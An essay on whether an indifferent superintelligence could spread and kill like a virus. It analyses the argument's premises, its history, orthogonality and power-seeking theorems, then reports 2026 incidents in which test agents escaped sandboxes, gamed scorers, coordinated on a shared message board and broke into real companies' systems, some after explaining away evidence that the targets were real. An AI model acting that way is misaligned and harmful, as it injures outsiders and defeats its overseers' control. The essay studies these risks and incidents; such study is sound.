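# Could an indifferent superintelligence do harm like an unleashed virus?

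## The scenario and the argument behind it

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, think such a system could kill people on a vast scale without any hostility towards them. In this scenario, the system is indifferent, meaning that it gives human welfare no weight when choosing its actions. Software is easy to copy, so a system able to set up working copies of itself on other machines might spread and be hard to contain, like a virus that has escaped from a laboratory.

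In one version of the scenario, a company trains a system to carry out long projects, and training leaves it with a goal that nobody intended and that has nothing to do with people. The system copies itself onto computers outside the company. It obtains money, pays people to do physical work, breaks into the software that runs critical infrastructure, and eventually directs machinery of its own. Its project takes up more and more land and energy. People die because they lived on that land and depended on that energy, and by the time governments understand what is happening, there is no single computer to switch off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe most of these steps in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president.

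### Five premises

Set out as an argument, the scenario rests on five claims:

1. People build a superintelligence.
2. At least one such system is indifferent to people.
3. What that system does in pursuit of its goals is incompatible with human safety.
4. The harm grows faster than people can respond.
5. People can neither confine the system beforehand nor stop it afterwards.

The scenario requires a superintelligence, though people could still do great damage with weaker systems. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls events "defeaters" if they would keep people or machines from building ever more intelligent machines despite having the ability. For example, a nuclear war could set technology back a long way, or people could decide that the outcome would be bad and prevent the research. The scenario doesn't require the machine to have a mind. Chalmers defines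 intelligence as outward performance, reasoning that a system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

If every superintelligence that people built gave real weight to human welfare, the remaining danger would come from people misusing one or from a well-disposed system making a terrible mistake. The indifference premise requires only one indifferent system, with one important exception. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that the first system to cross some threshold of ability might determine the outcome for everything that came later. In that case developers would have to get only one system right, but on the first attempt.

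Indifference alone does not cause harm. A chess engine gives no weight to human welfare, but it is harmless because playing chess does not compete with people for anything they need. A superintelligence with equally modest goals could also be indifferent and safe. The third premise therefore depends on the system's goals and how much of the world it needs to achieve them.

If harm grows slowly, people can investigate, withdraw the product and change the law, as they do after other industrial accidents, but slow harm can still end badly. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) quoted a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which robot industries compete for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond human reach. People who can't afford the necessities of life disappear. Moravec thought that taxes on the robots' output might first support people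 in comfort, perhaps for a long while. The catastrophe he forecast results from indifference but doesn't resemble a virus, and it could happen even if the premise about speed were false.

Finally, if people can contain the system, or find and shut down every copy after it escapes, the incident will end. It might be deadly, but it would not be the runaway outbreak that the comparison with a virus suggests.

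The scenario requires all five claims to be true, so moderate doubt about each one can make the whole much less likely than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. With 90% at each step it is 59%, and with 50% it is 3%. Each probability has to assume the earlier premises because the doubts are not independent. For example, a person who accepts that the harm would outrun any human response should think it less likely that people could stop the system. The calculation also leaves out every other way advanced AI could go badly, including Moravec's.

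Yudkowsky and Soares would reject such middling figures. The "if" in their title leaves the first premise open, but they treat the rest as nearly settled once it is true. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives their comparison to chess, where a spectator can be sure that the program Stockfish will beat any human player without knowing which moves it will make. The comparison correctly shows that people can sometimes predict a result without knowing the details. But confidence in Stockfish comes from a long record of games under fixed rules. There is no record of contests between people and a superintelligence, so confidence about the outcome has to come from the premises themselves.

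### How the argument took shape

The reasoning behind the first premise is the oldest part of the argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. Good was hopeful about this, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He raised control as a proviso, writing that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

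In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that Good had grasped the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge used the word "singularity" for the period of change that an intelligence explosion would bring, and he listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes. He also gave early arguments for two of the premises. He argued that people would build such machines because every advance in automation brings so much economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. To argue that confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought that a prisoner with years of their own time to think would surely come up with helpful advice that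 happened to lead to release.

Not everyone found these thought experiments persuasive. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden (2023) recalls that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at the very edge of the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden considers that scepticism reasonable for its time, because the early writers had neither a formal framework nor observations to support such large claims.

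The idea of virus-like spread came from Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines share a dangerous ability to replicate themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He had spent much of his career on computer networks and knew that replicating programs already existed there, but he wrote that at worst they took down a machine or a network. He worried about replication that does damage in the physical world.

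Yudkowsky gave the indifference premise its best-known form in his 2008 chapter. He wrote that the AI he feared would neither hate people nor love them, but that people are made of atoms it could use for something else. The chapter also contains an early version of the claim about speed. Yudkowsky imagined a very fast intelligence acquiring its own means of manufacture within about a week, and acknowledged that he had thought this up and could not calculate it. According to Burden, he founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build safe advanced AI, and the institute only later turned from building such systems to studying their dangers.

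Chalmers later recast Good's paragraph as a formal argument from human-level AI to superintelligence, so that critics could see which step they had to deny. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the ideas to a much wider public. As Burden recounts, Bostrom described a superintelligent system with the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system finds that it can make more by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it has a reason to stop its overseers from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. The example relies on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals.

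Burden also points out that Yudkowsky and Bostrom's work from this period assumed machines that always choose whatever action best serves a fixed goal. People, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, do not behave like that, and a superintelligence might not either. The paperclip example is much less convincing if the system pursues its goal only weakly or has several conflicting goals.

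By 2023 the heads of companies building AI had joined in. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day of its release, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Leaders of Meta did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement ranks AI with pandemics in importance but does not claim that AI would spread like a disease. Someone who feared that terrorists would misuse AI, for instance, could sign it while rejecting several of the five premises. The signatures therefore show how widespread the concern was but are poor evidence for this particular scenario.

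Yudkowsky and Soares put all the parts of the argument together in 2025. They also argued that the first premise is stronger than the conclusion requires. In a story in their book, a system about as able as a moderately gifted human genius is enough to defeat humanity. According to AI Frontiers, a human takes about 20 years to reach adulthood, whereas an AI can make many copies of itself almost immediately, all working towards the same goal, faster than people and without rest. On this view, numbers and coordination could make up for a lack of superhuman insight.

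### The machines in question

The AI systems that companies build today are models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote by hand. The most important kind is the language model, which learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word and can also answer questions, write programs and do much else. A model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are random at first. During training, an automatic procedure compares each output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely, repeating this billions of times. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the process to growing a plant, because developers supply the conditions but don't design the mechanism that results. Developers can read every weight in the finished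 model and still be unable to predict its behaviour from them.

Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run a copy of it. Many companies keep their weights secret and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can switch it off. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already made.

Compute, meaning processors and the machine time to use them, limits what a developer can train, and it would also limit how many copies of an escaped system could run at once. Burden reproduces estimates from 2022 that the compute used to train leading systems doubled roughly every two years from 1960 to 2010, then every 5.7 months until about 2015, and every 9.9 months after that. Vinge wrote that if the singularity was never going to come, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s.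 Training compute instead grew faster after 2010, but this is an imperfect check on his prediction because the total rises when companies buy more processors as well as when the processors improve.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human input. The tools may include a web browser, a command line or a bank account. AI Frontiers retells an example from Yudkowsky and Soares. OpenAI gave its model o1 a test in which it had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but one of the servers was not running because the programmers had made a mistake. The model found a way to start the server and then completed the task. Nobody had trained it or asked it to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as an early form of the persistence they expect from later systems. The case shows an agent taking a route that its developers had not foreseen,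 although it was still pursuing the goal they had set.

AI Frontiers wrote in September 2025 that AI systems were drafting legal briefs, solving advanced mathematical problems and diagnosing illnesses at expert level. The best systems of October 2026 are more capable, but researchers do not agree that any of them is a superintelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, so a machine that outdid every living mathematician would not qualify if it were mediocre at running a company or planning an experiment. Chalmers requires it to be as far above the cleverest human in intelligence as that human is above a mouse. Some forecasts of when it would arrive have already failed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021, an estimate he later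 disowned. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still prove right. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

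## Indifference as opposed to malice

The second premise requires at least one superintelligence that is indifferent to people, and the third requires its goals to conflict with human safety. Both concern the machine's goals rather than its intelligence. People often say that such a machine would "not care", which can mean several conditions that would endanger people in different ways.

### What indifference means

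Suppose a system compares its possible plans by giving each one a score:

score = G + w × H

Here G is how far the plan advances the system's own goal, H is how well people fare under it, and w is the weight the system gives to human welfare for its own sake. For an indifferent system, w is zero. For a malicious system, w is negative, so harm to people raises the score. If w is positive, the system cares about people at least a little. A real machine need not contain such a formula, but its choices could still fit one of these descriptions.

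A system that is indifferent to people, meaning that it does not value their welfare for its own sake, may still have practical reasons to treat them well. It might need them to run power stations or repair its hardware. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a hypothetical system whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. The system cooperates with people as long as it expects cooperation to produce the most digits, and destroys humanity once it expects that to produce more. Years of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that a system cared about people if behaving well had served its goal all along.

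Indifference also differs from ignorance. An indifferent system may accurately predict that a plan will kill a million people, but the prediction doesn't change the plan's score. If a harmless plan scores equally well, the system has no reason to prefer the deadly one. But if the deadly plan finishes an hour sooner, and time matters to the goal, the system will choose it.

An indifferent system would leave people alone wherever harming them gained it nothing, but a malicious one would not. Chalmers mentions a "singularity bomb", a machine whose designers make the destruction of the planet or of some population its main goal. It would seek out people even where they obstructed nothing, and no offer of land or energy would satisfy it. Someone could build a malicious machine on purpose, but there is little reason to expect one to arise by accident. Bostrom argues that resentment, loyalty and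 concern for reputation are typical of creatures that evolved in groups, and that an artificial mind need not have any of them. By the same reasoning, we can't assume that it would have compassion.

A weight slightly above zero may not be much safer than indifference. Suppose a plan adds 100 to G and takes 1,000 from H. An indifferent system gives the plan a score of 100. A system with a w of 0.05 gives it 50 and goes ahead, while a system with a w of 0.2 gives it minus 100 and refuses. But if the plan added 1,000 to G, the system with a w of 0.2 would go ahead too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) calls the failure at 0.05 "catastrophic underweighting" and the failure at 0.2 "rapid swamping", in which the value of some other goal outweighs the harm to people.

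### Ants, paperclips and happiness

The usual illustration of indifference is a builder who levels an anthill. The builder has nothing against ants and would have been just as content if the colony had lived in the next field. The builder is strictly indifferent only if they would give up nothing to spare the ants. Someone who would accept an afternoon's delay cares about the ants a little. Chalmers also uses ants in his reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers argues that a far more powerful system would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

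People matter to Bostrom's paperclip maker only as material, helpers or obstacles, much as ants matter to a builder. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom lists it beside a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, and argues that machines with such simple goals would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, but much less obvious for today's models, which learn from a vast amount of human writing.

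A system told to maximise happiness might rewire people's brains so that they feel permanent bliss. Such a system would not be indifferent, because it would give great weight to people's happiness and protect them from harm. However, its goal leaves out most of what people mean by a good life, such as making their own choices and knowing the truth about their situation. Chalmers describes a similar case, in which a system meant to fulfil human values does so by changing them.

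A superintelligence that cares about people but is mistaken about what is good for them could turn out worse than an indifferent one. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, observe that earlier work mostly treated extinction by an indifferent AI as the worst case. They argue that survival in conditions of enormous suffering would be worse on many moral views. An indifferent system has no lasting reason to keep people alive in such conditions, but a system that misunderstands their good might.

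Some dangerous things, such as landslides and viruses, have no goals. A strong enough barrier can stop a landslide, but a system with a goal might look for a way around it. An indifferent superintelligence would have no more malice towards its victims than a landslide does, but it could change its plans when people blocked them, as a human opponent can.

### Whether intelligence brings concern for people

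According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a mind far beyond ours would not have to recognise that people matter and act accordingly. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He allows minor exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

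The thesis draws support from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On Hume's view, a machine could believe that human suffering is bad and still do nothing to prevent it. Bostrom argues that his thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Its workings might even be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

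Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Chalmers reasons that if rationality grows with intelligence, and morality with rationality, then an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign. Developers would also find it harder to fix the values of later systems, because a more rational successor might reject its predecessor's values. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain. He adds that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality and need not increase with skill at planning.

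Bostrom makes a similar distinction with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning around it.

This argument depends largely on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as only skill at choosing means, which unsurprisingly leaves the ends open. A Kantian can accept the definition and still expect the machines that people actually build to gain moral insight along with planning skill, because the same learning might produce both. Chalmers leaves room for this, since he doubts that every AI will keep its goals separate from its reasoning, or that such a design is an effective route to AI. The orthogonality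 thesis therefore refutes the claim that a superintelligence would have to be good, but not the claim that it probably would be. Bostrom says explicitly that he is describing what is logically possible, while assessing the scenario requires an estimate of what is likely.

Even a moral system might not favour humans. Chalmers writes that if a system valued humans only as one form of conscious or intelligent life among others, humans' chances of survival would be unclear at best.

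The philosopher Alva Noë rejects Bostrom's framing of the problem. In an essay for NPR, Noë argues that if machines cannot have values, people are only trying to make safe appliances. If machines can have values, it is because they have needs, understand them and act on them, which makes them persons. Installing human values in them would then, in his view, be a form of slavery. People would instead have to persuade them not to be indifferent. Noë finds that prospect frightening, although he suggests that greater intelligence might also make them more reasonable.

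Noë's two options leave out the system that worries Bostrom, which plans effectively towards a goal but has no needs of its own. Calling that system an appliance would not make it safe. The charge of slavery is weaker for a model's first training than for later changes, because a model with random weights has no values for its developers to override. But Noë is right that retraining a being with interests of its own would raise a serious moral question. His hope for persuasion depends on the Kantian view that reason alone can lead a machine to care about suffering. An argument about human suffering can persuade a listener who already gives suffering some weight, but the machine that counts digits of pi starts out giving it none.

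Another objection is that a machine brilliant enough to follow an instruction to an absurd conclusion would surely understand that nobody had asked for that. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone. It refused, saying that the point of a cure was to save lives and reduce suffering.

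The standard reply is that understanding a wish is different from wanting to fulfill it. A tax adviser may know exactly what lawmakers intended and use a loophole anyway. An indifferent superintelligence would understand Russell's instruction perfectly, and might use that understanding to keep people from interfering.

This reply shows that understanding is not enough for safety, but the objection still has some force. The older stories assumed that programmers would have to write a machine's goal as a short formula, which the machine would follow to the letter. A language model receives its task in ordinary words, and the training that teaches it to interpret those words also shapes how it responds to them. Its understanding of what people want may therefore help determine its behaviour. Developers would still have to find out whether it does, and a model's own account of its intentions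 is not enough to establish that.

### Why different goals favour the same means

Orthogonality makes an indifferent superintelligence possible, but does not imply that it would do harm. The usual argument that it would comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), written for a 2008 conference, argues that a harmless goal does not guarantee a harmless machine. It describes several "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

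*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) uses a chess robot as its main example. The robot's utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it will win no more games, so preventing this becomes one of its subgoals. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it needs to stop him permanently. Nothing in the utility function counts against murder, so the robot kills him. It also benefits from more computing power and money, which gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and it can protect itself by placing copies in different locations.

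Omohundro's chess robot shows indifference more clearly than his comparison of it to a paranoid sociopath suggests. The robot gains nothing from the roboticist's death except safety from being unplugged, and if he gave up and went home, it would have no reason to follow him. It is more dangerous than an ordinary chess program because it can act in the world as well as make moves on the board.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his conference presentation, uses an argument from economics to explain why a machine might become so single-minded. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money at each step without getting closer to what they want. A machine able to redesign itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and Omohundro argues that in the limit it would behave as though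 it were maximising a single utility function. Bostrom points out, however, that a system that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them, and that removing them takes effort. If he is right, even a very capable machine could still have aims as inconsistent as people's.

Bostrom developed Omohundro's idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He lists five things that would help a system achieve a wide range of final goals: surviving, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and gaining resources. A system that places no value on its own survival may still need to survive to finish its work. Bostrom thinks that, for software, keeping the same goals matters more than preserving any particular copy, since another copy with the same goals could continue the work.

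Even a modest goal can be unsafe. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count and whether each one met the specification. Each test would add less certainty than the one before, but if testing had no downside for the machine and it had nothing better to do, it would never stop. A small downside or a rule about when to stop would end the testing.

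He also limits the thesis in ways that popular accounts often omit. If a system has no easy way to obtain or use resources, acquiring more may not be worth the effort. Powerful rivals would complicate its calculations, and he says that nobody yet fully understands how. People might be able to predict that the system will seek resources but not how it will do so.

### The decision tree

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical result about agents that choose the best possible action for a given goal. In the paper, a goal is a reward function, which gives a number to each state the agent can be in.

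A small case shows how the proof works. An agent must choose between shutting down and staying on. If it shuts down, it remains off forever. If it stays on, it can then move to state A or state B and remain there. The agent cares only about its final state. Suppose its goal assigns the values 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states in some order. There are six possible goals:

| Value of being off | Value of A | Value of B | Best first move |
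|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best for four of the six goals, although none of them includes survival. If staying on led to nine possible states instead of two, shutdown would be best for only one goal in ten.

The general proof swaps values. If shutdown is best for a goal, exchanging the value of being off with the value of A produces a goal for which staying on is best. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so goals that favour shutdown can never outnumber those that favour staying on. To determine what "most" goals favour, Turner and colleagues start with any reward function, shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action.

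They also define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't change it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number, and staying on has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two.

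The same reasoning applies to larger environments, such as the video game Pac-Man. Moving straight into a ghost ends the game, while other moves leave thousands of long-run outcomes possible. If the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, staying alive is best under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's actual score.

Turner and colleagues note that their theorem covers only perfectly optimal agents in environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can see everything relevant. Trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their situation. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say nobody yet understands formally when seeking power in this sense would take power away from anyone else.

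### From keeping options open to taking over

Thorstad thinks the theorem falls far short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. Power may help with many goals, but it is a further claim that intelligent agents will pursue it, and a much stronger one that they will pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

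He criticises the counting argument with an example in which the single off state in the small tree is replaced by Dreamland, ten states where the agent does nothing but count sheep. The tree now has twelve final states, and Dreamland contains the best one for ten out of every twelve goals. If counting states predicts behaviour, designers could make machines safe by adding pointless states. A defender might reply that a sensible agent would see the ten states as essentially the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original result about shutdown is much weaker.

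Thorstad also objects that a machine acts on the goal it has, however many shuffled goals would favour another action. Turner and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they allow that some goals may be more likely than others in practice. Training doesn't choose goals at random. Developers try to produce systems that finish a task and stop when asked, and the theorem cannot show how often they will succeed.

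The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But as Thorstad reports his argument, disempowering people might remove some of an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Gallow adds that tending to preserve options is different from tending to make them as secure as possible. An agent might avoid shutting itself down without taking over the world to ensure that nobody else could ever shut it down.

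A more sympathetic treatment, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), concludes that the idea of power as a convergent goal contains an important truth. It defines three strengths of convergence and finds that power is a convergent goal under several definitions of power, to different degrees. But it also finds that in many situations no relevant definition ranks the agent's options, so the tendency to seek power does not help predict what the agent will do.

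Thorstad's bank example depends on his having other values that hold him back. An agent indifferent to people lacks those values, so if the second premise is true, the example gives little reason to doubt the third. The example is better evidence against the second premise, because it suggests that capable machines might acquire scruples as people do. The objections to counting states still apply to an indifferent agent. Whether its goal requires enough resources to endanger people depends on the goal and on what else the agent can do, and no theorem determines either.

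The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that machines need not have a drive to preserve themselves, since people got theirs from evolution. Turner and colleagues cite a 2019 article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador among several works that attribute the fear of power-seeking machines to anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in things that lack them. Bostrom agrees that a machine need not value survival for its own sake, but they disagree about whether it would value survival as a means to other goals. As Russell put it in a line that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". LeCun's point is most convincing for systems that do short tasks and then stop. A system with a goal that extends years into the future would have a reason to keep running even without an instinct to do so.

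### How training could produce indifference

A machine could end up indifferent to people without anyone choosing that. A model starts training with random weights and no concern for anyone, so any concern for human welfare has to come from training. Developers can reward only behaviour that they observe and judge to be good, not concern itself, and a system that cares about people may behave just like one that has learned what its developers approve of.

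Researchers have seen small versions of this problem. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The reward was wrong in that case, but training can also fail when the reward is right. Another agent learned to open chests with keys and came to pursue the keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

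Thorstad doubts that such cases support the catastrophe argument. Many of them involve very simple systems, and he expects serious mistakes to become less likely as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He writes that no known example comes close to the failure the argument depends on. That is a fair reading of the tomato and key experiments, which show that training can miss its target but not that a system with broad knowledge of human life would miss it by so much. However, a more capable system could do far more damage with a small error and would be better at hiding one.

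Punishing bad behaviour may not solve the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that power-seeking often leads to results that earn reward. Negative feedback might therefore teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is monitoring it closely. A later revision cites a 2023 experiment in which language models played games, and those trained to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. This suggests that the training target matters, although a strategy that wins a game may not carry over to the real world.

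Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o is evidence against such indifference, but it is only one conversation with a model that others have since surpassed. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could recognise a monstrous plan and that its training led it to reject one when asked. An indifferent system that had learned to reassure people would give the same answer. A better test would give a model a task that it could finish more easily by ignoring someone's interests, with no sign that anyone was watching.

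## AI agents that overstepped their limits in 2026

In 2026, two AI companies and a government institute unintentionally ran something close to that test. They gave AI agents hard tasks, and some targeted outsiders' computers to complete their tasks, although nobody had asked them to harm those outsiders. The agents were much weaker than the superintelligence in the scenario, so these cases help show whether harm without malice requires superintelligence.

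### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of text, called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no internet access.

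Many of the tasks may have been impossible. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Agents that got stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. On 8 July, one of them found that agents could leave each other messages in a shared software store, and posted a request for help. Other agents soon found it. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved 22%.

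Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

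The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators could see there that the agents expected a scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the flag improperly. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks without the break-in.

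OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, as a search for solutions to the tasks. On either account, the agents were not hostile to Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Yet the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents joined in because they expected the results to be useful to everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help other agents. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task if other agents could learn from the results.

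Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained login details and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July, nine days after they first got into the servers.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training had begun leaving each other notes and finding ways onto the internet. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the software store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept using the store so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, switched to a fresh one and resumed testing on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day.

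Training had also encouraged this behaviour. For example, one agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original instead. It earned a reward for handing in the copy, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

### Claude on the open internet

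OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. In each case, the model's task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

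One fictional target had the same name as a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company, broke in and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, its reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but it continued anyway. In two of them, it justified continuing by reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public library that programmers use to install software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package in the hour or so before the library removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details found there to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned that the internet it could reach was simulated, partly because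 the clocks showed 2026.

The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

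Anthropic first judged that the incidents had more to do with faulty operations than with the models' tendencies. After further experiments, it revised that view and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and was reckless about the consequences. Even the research model's decision to stop seems to have been partly luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

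### Unsanctioned actions in London

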